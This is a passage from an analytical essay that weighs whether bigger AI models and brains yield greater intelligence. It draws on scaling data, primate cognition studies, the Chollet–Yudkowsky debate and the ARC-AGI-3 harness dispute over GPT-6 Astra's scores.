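We can come closer to isolating the effect of size by comparing models that one developer released at about the same time, because they usually share a design and much of their training data. The scores below come from Epoch AI's table, and we calculated the gains from them.

| Models compared | Increase in parameters | Gain in ECI | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
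| Qwen2.5-Coder, 0.5 to 3 billion | 6 times | 20.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 to 32 billion | 11 times | 12.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 9 times | 10.1 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 6 times | 3.5 | 1.4 |

Larger models do better in both families, but each doubling adds less as the models grow. The individual scores are imprecise. For example, Epoch's 90% interval for the smallest Llama 3.1 model runs from 104 to 121. There are exceptions, such as Inkling-Small, which scored slightly higher than Inkling.

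Models of about the same size have become much better. Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 109.7 in February 2023, and its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 127.4 in December 2024. That 17.7-point gain is larger than the 13.6-point gap between the smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models, although the largest has 50 times as many parameters as the smallest. Google DeepMind's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored 142.4 in April 2026, well above the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 13 times as many parameters.

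Some of this was algorithmic progress, which lets developers get more ability from the same compute, and some was extra compute that the parameter count doesn't reflect. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers now deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. This makes the models cheap to run, though it isn't the best use of a training budget. Parameter count is therefore a poor guide to how much compute went into training a model, and an even poorer guide to how capable the model is.

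### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

Reasoning models differ from earlier ones in two main ways. Developers train them with much more reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The models also use more compute when they answer, because they produce many more tokens. Epoch notes that these changes arrived within a few months of each other, so it can't separate their effects in its trends.

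Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3, both released in July 2025 with 235 billion parameters, give some idea of the combined effect. The "Thinking" version scored 144.8 and the "Instruct" version, which answers more directly, scored 139.0. This 5.7-point difference is greater than the gain from making Llama 3.1 almost six times larger. OpenAI's "Pro" versions, which use still more compute on each question, score between 0.3 and 3 points above the ordinary versions.

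Thinking for longer also takes computing power, so these gains come partly from having more of it, though the model itself is no larger. The closest human equivalent is giving someone an extra hour to solve a problem, rather than a bigger brain.

OpenAI seems to have made GPT-5 much more capable than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 scores 150.0 on the ECI and GPT-4.5 scores 137.6. Extra training compute may still have helped, since we don't know how well GPT-5's methods would have worked with as much compute as GPT-4.5 used. Researchers also use a lot of compute on the experiments that lead to better methods, which a figure for the final training run doesn't include.

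The timing is another reason to doubt that reasoning models account for all of the acceleration in the ECI. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. The date may be imprecise, or something else may have started the faster trend. Epoch also counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its comparison of reasoning and non-reasoning models is partly a comparison of newer and older models.

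### Do all domains improve together?

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher across a broad range of subjects, as we would expect from better training on general text. Internet text covers law, cookery and chemistry, so a model that learns more from it can improve in all three. This pattern also fits the strong correlations Krakauer found between benchmark scores.

Reinforcement learning is easiest to use when a program can check the answer, as it can in mathematics but not in architectural design. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, and that these were concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work.

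Scores on the fourth measure, WeirdML, rose at a steady rate. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under these limits. If so, training on one kind of programming doesn't fully carry over to another. But Epoch had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

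Newer models are similarly uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presents that model as a leader in software engineering, science and professional work. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reports large gains on an independent coding index, but about the same performance as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on a broader index.

High scores on familiar tests may also overstate how broad a model's ability is, because developers know which tests matter. Dhar and colleagues describe an engineer who designs a robot for handball and badminton and finds that it fails at polo. The robot would score very highly on an index that averages only handball and badminton.

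Tests of paid work reduce this problem because they are closer to what people want from a model. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out, and that Claude Fable 5 later succeeded on 15.8%.

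So gains reach domains where no program can check the answer, although some of the improvement may be due to the later systems' better supporting software. Fable 5 still failed on more than four-fifths of the projects. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported testing six models on its own staff's work. None met the standard it expects of employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest ECI scores.

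This evidence supports the idea of a general ability that improves across many domains, but at very different speeds. We can't tell from it how much of the unevenness would remain if developers only made models larger, because none of these tests varied model size alone.

### Diminishing returns

The philosophers David Thorstad and Toby Ord are among those who argue that extra computing power brings diminishing returns. Yudkowsky sets out a strong version of this view, though he does not hold it. In this version, each equal gain in performance on most interesting problems in computer science requires multiplying the compute, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially and the easy improvements run out first.

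If this is right, an AI system can't gain much by working on its own improvement. Suppose w units of work produce log₂ w units of improvement, so a million units of work produce about 20. If the system puts those 20 units back into the work, its total improvement rises from 19.93157 to 19.93160. Further rounds add even less.

Scaling laws give this argument some support. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about 92 times as much. If the price of compute had not changed and all the money had gone into one training run, the corrected formula implies that the increase would have cut the loss above the floor by about 55%. Halving the remainder would take roughly $2 trillion a year. Cheaper chips and better methods reduce this cost, but developers have to keep finding them.

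This need not stop progress soon. In a report commissioned by Google DeepMind, Epoch AI extrapolated the growth in compute, power and data to 2030 and concluded that developers could probably overcome each bottleneck it examined.

Small improvements in a score can make new kinds of work possible. Suppose a task has 100 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. A system that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish the task 13% of the time. At 99% it will finish 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it will finish 90% of the time. An increase of less than two percentage points in accuracy on each step can therefore turn a system that usually fails into one that someone might pay to use.

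The research organisation METR measures something similar with its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Globaia gives the horizon's doubling time as four months. At 14 points a year, the ECI rises by fewer than five points in that time. We can therefore describe the same progress as steady or exponential, depending on the measure. The Remote Labor Index fits this pattern too, because Fable 5 completed almost twice as many of its projects as Claude Opus 4.8 with an ECI score only 4.8 points higher.

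In reply, Yudkowsky again argues from human evolution, this time from its pace. Evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admits that this summary is "incredibly oversimplified". It is also better evidence about the returns on better designs than about the returns on size.

Diminishing returns matter less to the argument from brain size than whether the total gain is large before the money or data runs out. A machine that needs 50 times the compute for each useful improvement may still make several improvements beyond human level. But a proponent can't infer that a machine with a million times more hardware would be a million times more intelligent, or how far it would surpass people.

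### Parameters and synapses

People sometimes compare the number of parameters in a model with the number of synapses in a brain. A human brain has about 250 times as many synapses as a 405-billion-parameter model has parameters. If we compare storage instead, at 16 bits per parameter and 5 bits per synapse, the brain has only about 77 times as much. Some models also use only part of their network for each token, so it is unclear whether we should compare synapses with all of a model's parameters or only with those it uses at a time. For example, the "35B-A3B" in the name of a Qwen model in Epoch AI's table means that it has 35 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token.

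These comparisons can show that a particular ability doesn't require the hundred trillion adjustable connections of a human brain. If a model with far fewer parameters passes a graduate-level science exam, then passing it doesn't require that many. But we can't use them to predict when a model will match a person's general ability. Parameter counts don't even rank AI models correctly, as Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 show, and brains and models differ far more than two language models do.

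Training compute is a slightly better basis for comparison, but it has the same problem. Carlsmith estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 6 × 10²³ in its first 20 years. Hoffmann and colleagues used about the same number to train the language model Chinchilla in 2022, but Chinchilla could not do most of what a 20-year-old can. The brain estimate could be wrong by a large factor. Chinchilla also learned from 1.4 trillion tokens, which would take a person about 8,000 years to read at 250 words a minute without a break. A 20-year-old has learned from far less text, so using about as much computation as the brain's estimated total did not give Chinchilla the brain's ability to learn from limited experience.

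## How much of human problem solving depends on tools and culture?

A 20-year-old has also learned without reading, from two decades among people who demonstrate, correct and explain things. Chollet and the writer Magnus Vinding think that proponents of the argument from brain size credit the brain with much of what people can do because of this inheritance. If they are right, the gap between people and chimpanzees can't show what a larger brain, or a larger machine, would achieve.

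### Two versions of the objection

In *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky answered for MIRI, Chollet argues that most human intelligence lies outside the brain, in books, computers, mathematics and science. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would have spoken one language of fewer than 5,000 words, never learned to read and met few intellectual challenges. Chollet concludes that our surroundings now hold us back more than our brains do. He compares improving only the brain to speeding up a factory's conveyor belt and expecting the factory to produce more. He adds that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have the extraordinary power over their circumstances that they would have if brains were decisive.

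In *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, Vinding treats the brain as one tool among many. He argues that a clever brain in a body without arms or legs could think about escaping from a lion but couldn't do it. People overcame lions because they had hands, vocal cords, an upright walk and a brain that can acquire culture, and used all of these to develop more tools. He compares intelligence to a country's GDP, a single informative number that depends on countless things. On his view, the brain is "a necessary but, for virtually all of our purposes, insufficient subset" of what lets people achieve their goals.

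He also thinks people use "intelligence" to mean either cognitive ability, such as memory and reasoning, or the ability to achieve goals, which also depends on equipment, knowledge and other people. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (Jebari and Lundborg, 2018) similarly distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technology.

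An argument can slide from one meaning to the other:

1. Intelligence let people dominate other species.
2. Larger brains, and larger machines, have more intelligence.
3. So a much larger machine could dominate people.

The first step is plausible if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals, including with the help of spears, farms and language. But the evidence for the second step, such as the correlation between brain size and IQ, is about cognitive ability. The conclusion follows only if extra cognitive ability greatly increases the ability to achieve goals, which Chollet and Vinding dispute.

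Muehlhauser comes close to treating the ability to achieve goals as a property of the brain alone. In *Playing Taboo with “Intelligence”*, he defines intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, as the ability to achieve goals, and credits it with human dominance over other species. Elsewhere he attributes the limits of human intelligence to the narrow birth canal and slow neurons, but these limit only the brain, not tools or culture.

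We can avoid crediting intelligence with what tools and culture contribute by comparing minds that have the same equipment and information. But then we can't use the Moon landing to measure how much more intelligent people are than chimpanzees, because chimpanzees didn't have rockets or physics textbooks.

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that some objects outside the head are part of the mind. If so, we may not be able to separate a mind from its tools. Korth (2025), in *Tool evolution as a prerequisite for consciousness*, gives the example of a diary. Instead of memorising weeks of appointments, its owner remembers only to look in the diary, so losing it is like losing part of the brain.

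If a diary is part of its owner's mind, taking it away would make a comparison unfair. But the argument from brain size doesn't depend on where we draw the boundary of the mind, because we can still ask how much more a person would achieve with a larger brain and the same diary.

### Toddlers and apes

Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans (*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, 2007). If people simply have more general intelligence than apes, the children should have been ahead by about the same margin on every kind of task. If people mainly have a talent for culture, children too young for school should have been ahead only on social tasks. The table gives the results overall and for some of the 16 tasks.

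| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Telling which tools would work | 71% | 61% | 63% |
| **All social tasks** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues conclude that people evolved special social skills for absorbing their group's knowledge, and that most other distinctively human abilities develop from these. Tomasello (2007), who worked on the study, writes that human thinking is different because people can learn through other people and the things they make, not because they have "more individual brainpower."

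The social result depends heavily on the copying task, which had only three trials but counted for a third of the social score. Without it, the children's lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20. The children also did better than the apes on three of the four tasks about cause and effect. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the human speciality may therefore be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, which would be a broader ability than a talent for culture.

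Age is a harder problem, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average and a ten-year-old child would do far better than a toddler on the physical tasks. Herrmann and colleagues chose toddlers because schooling would have helped an older child, but as a result the study can't distinguish an individual ability that develops late from one that culture supplies.

Critics also doubt that apes and children took the tests on equal terms. *The mismeasure of ape social cognition* objects that researchers who compare the two typically test the apes in cages but not the children. Herrmann and colleagues reply that the children were shyer than the apes with new things, and that boldness didn't predict social scores in any species. *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, a 2026 review, warns against treating results from deprived or traumatised apes as the upper limit of what apes can do.

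Results from other species cast more doubt on what the tests measure. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) found that macaques and baboons did about as well as apes. According to *The lemur baseline*, lemurs also matched apes and monkeys on the social tasks, although a chimpanzee's brain is more than 200 times the size of a mouse lemur's. Either such differences in brain size matter very little, or the tests miss much of what a larger brain adds. The tie on physical tasks therefore doesn't show that people and chimpanzees have equal general intelligence.

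### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

Henrich, an anthropologist who studies cultural evolution, uses the fate of explorers as evidence. *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* recounts a case that he described with Richard McElreath. In 1860 Robert Burke set out to cross the Australian desert. He died on the journey despite his expedition's advanced equipment and long stay in the desert. Aboriginal people, whose brains were no larger than his, had lived in the region for many generations.

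Reasoning can even be a disadvantage. Bitter manioc is a root that contains cyanide, and people make it edible by soaking and toasting it for a long time. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture* explains that even amounts of cyanide too small to taste can do serious harm over the years. A cook who copied every step without understanding why would therefore be healthier than a clever cook who skipped a step to save work and found that the food still tasted fine.

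Trial and error also fails when a near miss brings no reward. Acerbi, Tennie and Mesoudi (2016), in *Social learning solves the problem of narrow-peaked search landscapes*, had people design virtual arrowheads for simulated hunts. In one version, designs became more successful as they approached the best one, so players could improve gradually. In another, designs close to the best one gave no useful guidance. Copying a successful player avoids this problem, because the copier doesn't have to find the design again.

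Other experiments test how knowledge builds up. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* describes how Caldwell and Millen had groups of four build towers from spaghetti and modelling clay. They kept replacing members with newcomers to simulate generations, and the towers got taller with each generation. In a later study of harder tasks, such as tying complex knots, skills built up much better when each newcomer could watch five people instead of one.

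In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) found that groups designed more complex virtual objects than any person could alone in the same time. Large groups did best when their members were only partly connected. But individual reasoning was also important in producing new designs.

Bigger groups don't always make more cumulative progress. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, had successive generations make paper planes, and the smaller populations improved the most. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* reviews such experiments and finds that teaching and language make cumulative progress more likely. It also notes that a technique can improve over generations even if nobody understands why it works, as long as people copy whatever succeeds.

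Societies can lose techniques too. According to *High Selection Pressure Promotes Increase in Cumulative Adaptive Culture*, some of the more complex tools of Middle Stone Age South Africa seem to have lasted only a short time before simpler ones replaced them. Some researchers attribute a later loss of techniques in Tasmania to a fall in population. Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014), in *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, show that this explanation depends on how the models define complexity. Under a definition by the economist Herbert Simon, population size matters much less, and we can't tell from the available evidence which definition is right.

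Nobody in these cases could manage without inherited knowledge, which strongly supports part of Chollet's claim. But Burke and the people who lived in the desert had similar brains, so comparing them can't show how much difference a better brain would make.

### Did culture make brains larger?

According to the cultural brain hypothesis, larger brains evolved because they could store and manage more knowledge, much of it copied from others. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018) model this process mathematically in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. The process can reinforce itself, because when a group knows more, its members gain more from a brain that can hold the extra knowledge, and larger brains then allow the group to know still more.

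Much of the evidence comes from comparing species. *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* cites studies of primates, whales and dolphins that found more social learning in species with larger brains. These correlations don't show whether the larger brains or the social learning came first. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared two closely related species in zoos. Sumatran orangutans, which are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones, were better at solving problems. This fits the idea that a species with more chances to learn from others also evolves better individual learning.

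Cumulative culture seems to have begun too late to explain most human brain growth. Korth cites an estimate that it began about 600,000 years ago. By then *Homo erectus*, which already had more than two-thirds as many neurons as we do, had existed for more than a million years. Simpler kinds of copying, which many animals can do, may have contributed to the earlier growth.

If the hypothesis is right, the growth of our ancestors' brains is weaker evidence that bigger brains are better at reasoning. Brains may have grown because there was more worth remembering. A much larger memory would then be useful only as long as there was more useful knowledge to store.

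No single person can now make or use all the tools of a modern state, so people have to specialise and then explain their specialities to each other. A mind that could master every speciality could still have a large advantage, because it might notice connections that no specialist would.

### Culture as a one-time gain

*Chimps, Humans, and AI* (Vinding, 2020) calls the gap between people and chimpanzees a "zero-to-one difference" because people gained symbolic language and a great deal of technology that improves over generations, having started with neither. Later progress can only improve on these. Physics already exists, for example, so a better theory of planetary motion would add only a little accuracy. Vinding also points out that most of this change took place between early humans and modern ones, not between chimpanzees and early humans.

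Yudkowsky had already considered this argument in 2013. He accepts that people are more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate much better, so we can't give their brains all the credit for the Moon landing. The more credit we give to writing, the less remains for larger brains. He compares this to a portfolio that gained 20% in a year, where a higher return on the shares would mean a lower return on the bonds.

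An imaginary opponent replies that the causes can't be separated so neatly. Even if engineers could transfer skills from one chimpanzee's brain to another's, chimpanzees would probably never understand linear algebra, because no chimpanzee would have that skill to transfer. Yudkowsky answers that it still took more than one brain to discover electricity. Speech and writing let people build on each other's thinking over centuries, and a species can gain that ability only once.

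Our species may not have fully crossed the communication threshold. People can't copy whole skills into each other's heads, as AI systems might be able to do. Yudkowsky suggests that we could be 1% over the threshold rather than 99%, but he adds that the first 1% may bring most of the benefit.

A simple formula shows how. Suppose that each of N people can use a share c of everyone else's thinking. Each person then has the benefit of this many people's work:

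1 + c × (N − 1)

| People | Share of others' thinking | Benefit, in people's work |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0% | 1 |
| 100 million | 1% | about 1 million |
| 100 million | 99% | about 99 million |
| 1,000 | 1% | about 11 |
| 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 |

Sharing the first 1% multiplies the benefit by a million, while going from sharing 1% to sharing 99% multiplies it by only 99. A thousand people who share everything also can't compete with 100 million who share 1%. The much smaller later gain supports Vinding, but a 99-fold increase is still enormous, so a later gain needn't match the first to matter. Yudkowsky also asks why the printing press seems to have brought greater returns than speech or writing if humans had already crossed the main threshold.

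Yudkowsky also considers a threshold of abstraction. People can grasp the number thirty-seven, which he says chimpanzees can't represent. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable, so there is nothing further to gain. Yudkowsky finds this less convincing than the argument about communication, because some people probably can't understand linear algebra. With endless time and paper, such a person could simulate John von Neumann's brain by following instructions, but still wouldn't understand the algebra.

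He concludes that our ancestors probably crossed important thresholds, but he is "extremely skeptical" that none remain. We have no good reason to think that human minds are at the last one. But the argument from brain size also needs a reason to expect that size will take a mind across the next one. Of the abilities that Yudkowsky says people lack, expanding onto new hardware involves size, but rewriting one's own code and reasoning for a long time without errors do not.

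Vinding uses chess to question how far ability could rise above the human level. A beginner rates around 300 on the Elo scale, which predicts the results of games. The highest rating anyone has achieved is Carlsen's 2,882, and estimates put perfect play at about 3,600. The best human is therefore much closer to perfect play than to a beginner. Yudkowsky's scale of intelligence, which places the village idiot next to Einstein, would lead us to expect the opposite.

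Vinding grants that chess is only one example. It is a poor one for comparing brains because beginners can gain many hundreds of points through study without their brains growing, so much of the range in ratings is due to learning. Perfect play also limits how high chess ratings can go, and we don't know of a similar limit in science or engineering.

### Can a mind do without inherited knowledge?

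Chimpanzees have had plenty of access to human tools but haven't built a civilisation. The apes in Herrmann and colleagues' study grew up in close contact with people but rarely copied a solution that a person showed them. Tools and teachers are not enough without a suitable brain, and Vinding agrees that the brain is necessary. But the example doesn't show that a brain larger than a human's would get more out of the same tools.

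Even if culture explains the Moon landing, some change in our ancestors' brains has to explain how humans came to have culture. Yudkowsky remarks that human civilisation taught itself, because "we didn't learn from aliens". MacLean (2016) distinguishes how people became so cultural from what cumulative culture did for our collective thinking.

Chollet cites children who grow up outside human society and never acquire language as evidence that human problem solving depends on culture. Yudkowsky replies that the visual part of the brain doesn't develop properly without light either, yet nobody thinks the ability to see is stored in the light. Evolution can produce a brain whose development relies on anything that is always present in its surroundings. Human children have always had other people around them, so these cases show that a child's brain needs other people to develop, but not how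 much of the brain's ability comes from them.

AlphaGo Zero is Yudkowsky's main evidence that a machine can go beyond the knowledge a culture has accumulated. The original AlphaGo started by learning from a huge collection of human games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started without them, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human player. Yudkowsky writes that not even von Neumann could have reinvented the game's strategy alone and then beaten the world's best players. He sees no strong reason why a more general machine couldn't do the same with scientific research.

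One difference between learning Go and learning to cook manioc safely is feedback. Go has exact rules and a clear result, and a computer can play an enormous number of games in a day. The harm from badly cooked manioc takes years to appear, and no one can live the same years again to test another method. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence only for domains where a program can check the answers. Yudkowsky is right that needing *some* experience doesn't mean needing decades of it, but we have to find out how much a machine would need in each domain separately.

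A machine can learn from human writing, as language models already do, so it doesn't have to start from nothing. This is a better reply to Chollet than AlphaGo Zero, because we can accept that inherited knowledge matters and still argue that machines can inherit it. They will still miss some of it, since people learn many skills by watching others and never write them down.

Yudkowsky also cites a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed their moves online, led by four chess masters. He infers that human brains work together very inefficiently, since Kasparov's opponents had thousands of times as much brain as he did. That is a fair point about pooling the thinking of living people, but the game doesn't show what a brain can do without culture, because Kasparov had learned from generations of earlier players.

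Chollet could reply that the environment still limits the speed of progress. If researchers spend 2% of a project's time waiting for things that a faster brain can't speed up, such as experiments or chip deliveries, then thinking 1,000 times faster will let them finish about 48 times faster. If they spend half the time waiting, they will finish only about twice as fast. Yudkowsky guesses that AI researchers sped up 1,000 times might make progress about 50 times faster, which implies that waiting takes up around 2% of the time. Chollet's claim that brains aren't the bottleneck requires a much larger share.

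In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding expects such delays to become important quickly. Even with a million times as many agents writing software, progress would soon depend on making hardware and supplying energy. He quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who regards Intel as a superhuman intelligence made of people and computers. Intel uses its chips to design better ones, yet its growth has slowed. But Intel relied on human engineers for much of that work, so it isn't a close model of a company in which every worker is a machine.

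### What a much larger mind could achieve

Both sides agree that brains and culture contributed to human success, but they disagree about how the two combine. There are at least three possibilities.

| How brain and culture combine | A much larger mind without human culture | A much larger mind with human culture |
|---|---|---|
| The brain is the sole cause, and culture is its by-product | It soon rebuilds and overtakes human knowledge | It overtakes people a little sooner |
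| The brain is a threshold for culture | It achieves little | It achieves about as much as a capable, well-educated person |
| Brain and tools multiply each other | It achieves little at first | It achieves far more than a person, unless something else holds it back |

Hardly anyone argues that the brain alone explains human problem solving, and Burke's expedition is evidence against that view. So is the fact that people 10,000 years ago had brains like ours but could do very little of what we can. A much larger mind might still do alone what no person could, as AlphaGo Zero did in Go.

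If brainpower mattered only up to a threshold, we would expect people who share a culture to achieve roughly the same things. They don't, and in Derex and Boyd's experiment, how well individuals reasoned affected what groups could produce. Chollet may be right that the most intelligent people don't achieve in proportion to their intelligence. But as Yudkowsky points out, none of them had a brain 100 times larger than average, so we can't learn from their lives what such a brain would do.

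The idea that brain and tools multiply each other fits the evidence best. It explains why chimpanzees get little from human tools and why explorers get little from human brains without local knowledge. It can also explain how brains and culture could have grown together. We can write it as:

achievement = brain^a × tools^b

The exponents a and b measure how much achievement grows when only the brain improves (a) or only the tools improve (b). If a is 0.5, a brain 100 times better achieves ten times as much with the same tools. If a is 0.1, it achieves only 1.6 times as much. Chollet and Vinding in effect expect a low value of a, while proponents of the argument from brain size need a fairly high one. We can't work out a by comparing people with chimpanzees, because people have both better brains and better tools.

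## When an AI system uses tools, what does its score measure?

People and chimpanzees differ in both brains and tools, but AI testers can vary the model and the tools separately. They can give two models the same tools, or test one model with different sets of tools. This is worth doing because developers rarely use a model by itself. They usually put it inside a harness, the software that manages its memory, its tools and its repeated attempts at a task.

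Search engines, code interpreters, external memory and repeated attempts can all raise a score without any change to the model. A search engine finds facts that the model never learned. A code interpreter does exact arithmetic and can check thousands of possibilities in a second. External memory, such as a file of notes, stores what no longer fits in the context window, the text a model can process at once. Repeated attempts help most when the system can check which answers are right. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time will solve it at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so a system that picks out the correct attempt raises the score on such problems from 30% to 83%.

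The argument from brain size is about the model itself, so a tool-using system's high score supports the argument only to the extent that the score is due to the model rather than the tools.

### What ARC-AGI-3 measures

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 to test how efficiently a system learns something new. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of puzzle games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover them by experimenting. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so general knowledge doesn't help much.

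Of the 135 games, 25 are public. The foundation keeps 55 private for testing commercial models and another 55 for a competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and work differently, so that practice on the public games gives little advantage.

The score compares the number of moves a system makes with the number people need, which is roughly the median among those who finished the level:

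level score = (human moves ÷ system's moves)²

If people need 10 moves to finish a level and the system takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the last. A system that matches people on the first three levels, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 47%. A system gets a limited bonus for beating people on a level, but it can't score more than 100% on a game.

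The foundation reports that humans can solve all the games, but this doesn't mean that everyone can. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. A system that scores 100% is therefore well ahead of a typical person.

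ARC-AGI-3 counts only the moves a system makes in the game. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that neither thinking time nor computation outside the game lowers the score. A system could spend an hour on each move, or write its own copy of the game and try out thousands of moves there. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a system needs, regardless of how much hardware it uses. This fits the argument from brain size, which doesn't require machines to be economical with hardware.

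### One model, two harnesses

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

The two harnesses differ in what they keep from one move to the next. Like other reasoning models, Astra reasons privately before it replies. ARC Prize's Standard harness discards this reasoning after every move and keeps only the notes Astra put in its visible reply. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the reasoning between moves. When the conversation gets too long, it also replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction.

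OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. Its researchers found that the model was working out each game from scratch on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost track of what it had already tried.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for each level of reasoning effort, the setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

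| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra's two well-known scores come from different effort settings, 62.7% from maximum effort and 99.9% from high effort. When both harnesses ran at maximum effort, the better memory raised Astra's score by 36 percentage points.

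The value of extra thinking also depended on the harness. Astra gained 45 points between low and maximum effort in the Standard harness, but less than one point in the Provider Adapter, where there was hardly any room to improve. Under the Standard harness, the model probably spent much of its extra thinking recovering what it had already worked out. So the marginal return on computing power depends on both the model and the harness, and a poor harness can make it look large.

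Astra also did better in the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because, with private reasoning switched off, the model wrote its reasoning in its visible reply, which the harness kept.

### How ARC Prize and OpenAI read the scores

ARC Prize now reports scores from both harnesses, which it regards as measuring different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter measures how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed for it.

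OpenAI argued in July that a benchmark score always depends partly on settings and prompts, and that testers should use the settings people use in practice. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize replied to the July results by defending a standard setup without any company's special settings, because this makes comparisons fair. OpenAI later presented a score of 99.9% as reaching the ceiling of ARC-AGI-3 when it announced GPT-6 Astra.

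ARC Prize is right that comparing companies requires a shared setup. Many reports, including TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% on the Standard harness and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, though. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, and we wouldn't normally call that memory a tool. ARC Prize's human testers could rely on it, although they had no scratch pad. The Standard harness gives a model a scratch pad but doesn't preserve the model's earlier reasoning. The Provider Adapter's memory features also contain no information about the games, so Astra still had to discover the rules.

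With those features and maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could solve the games. However, Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

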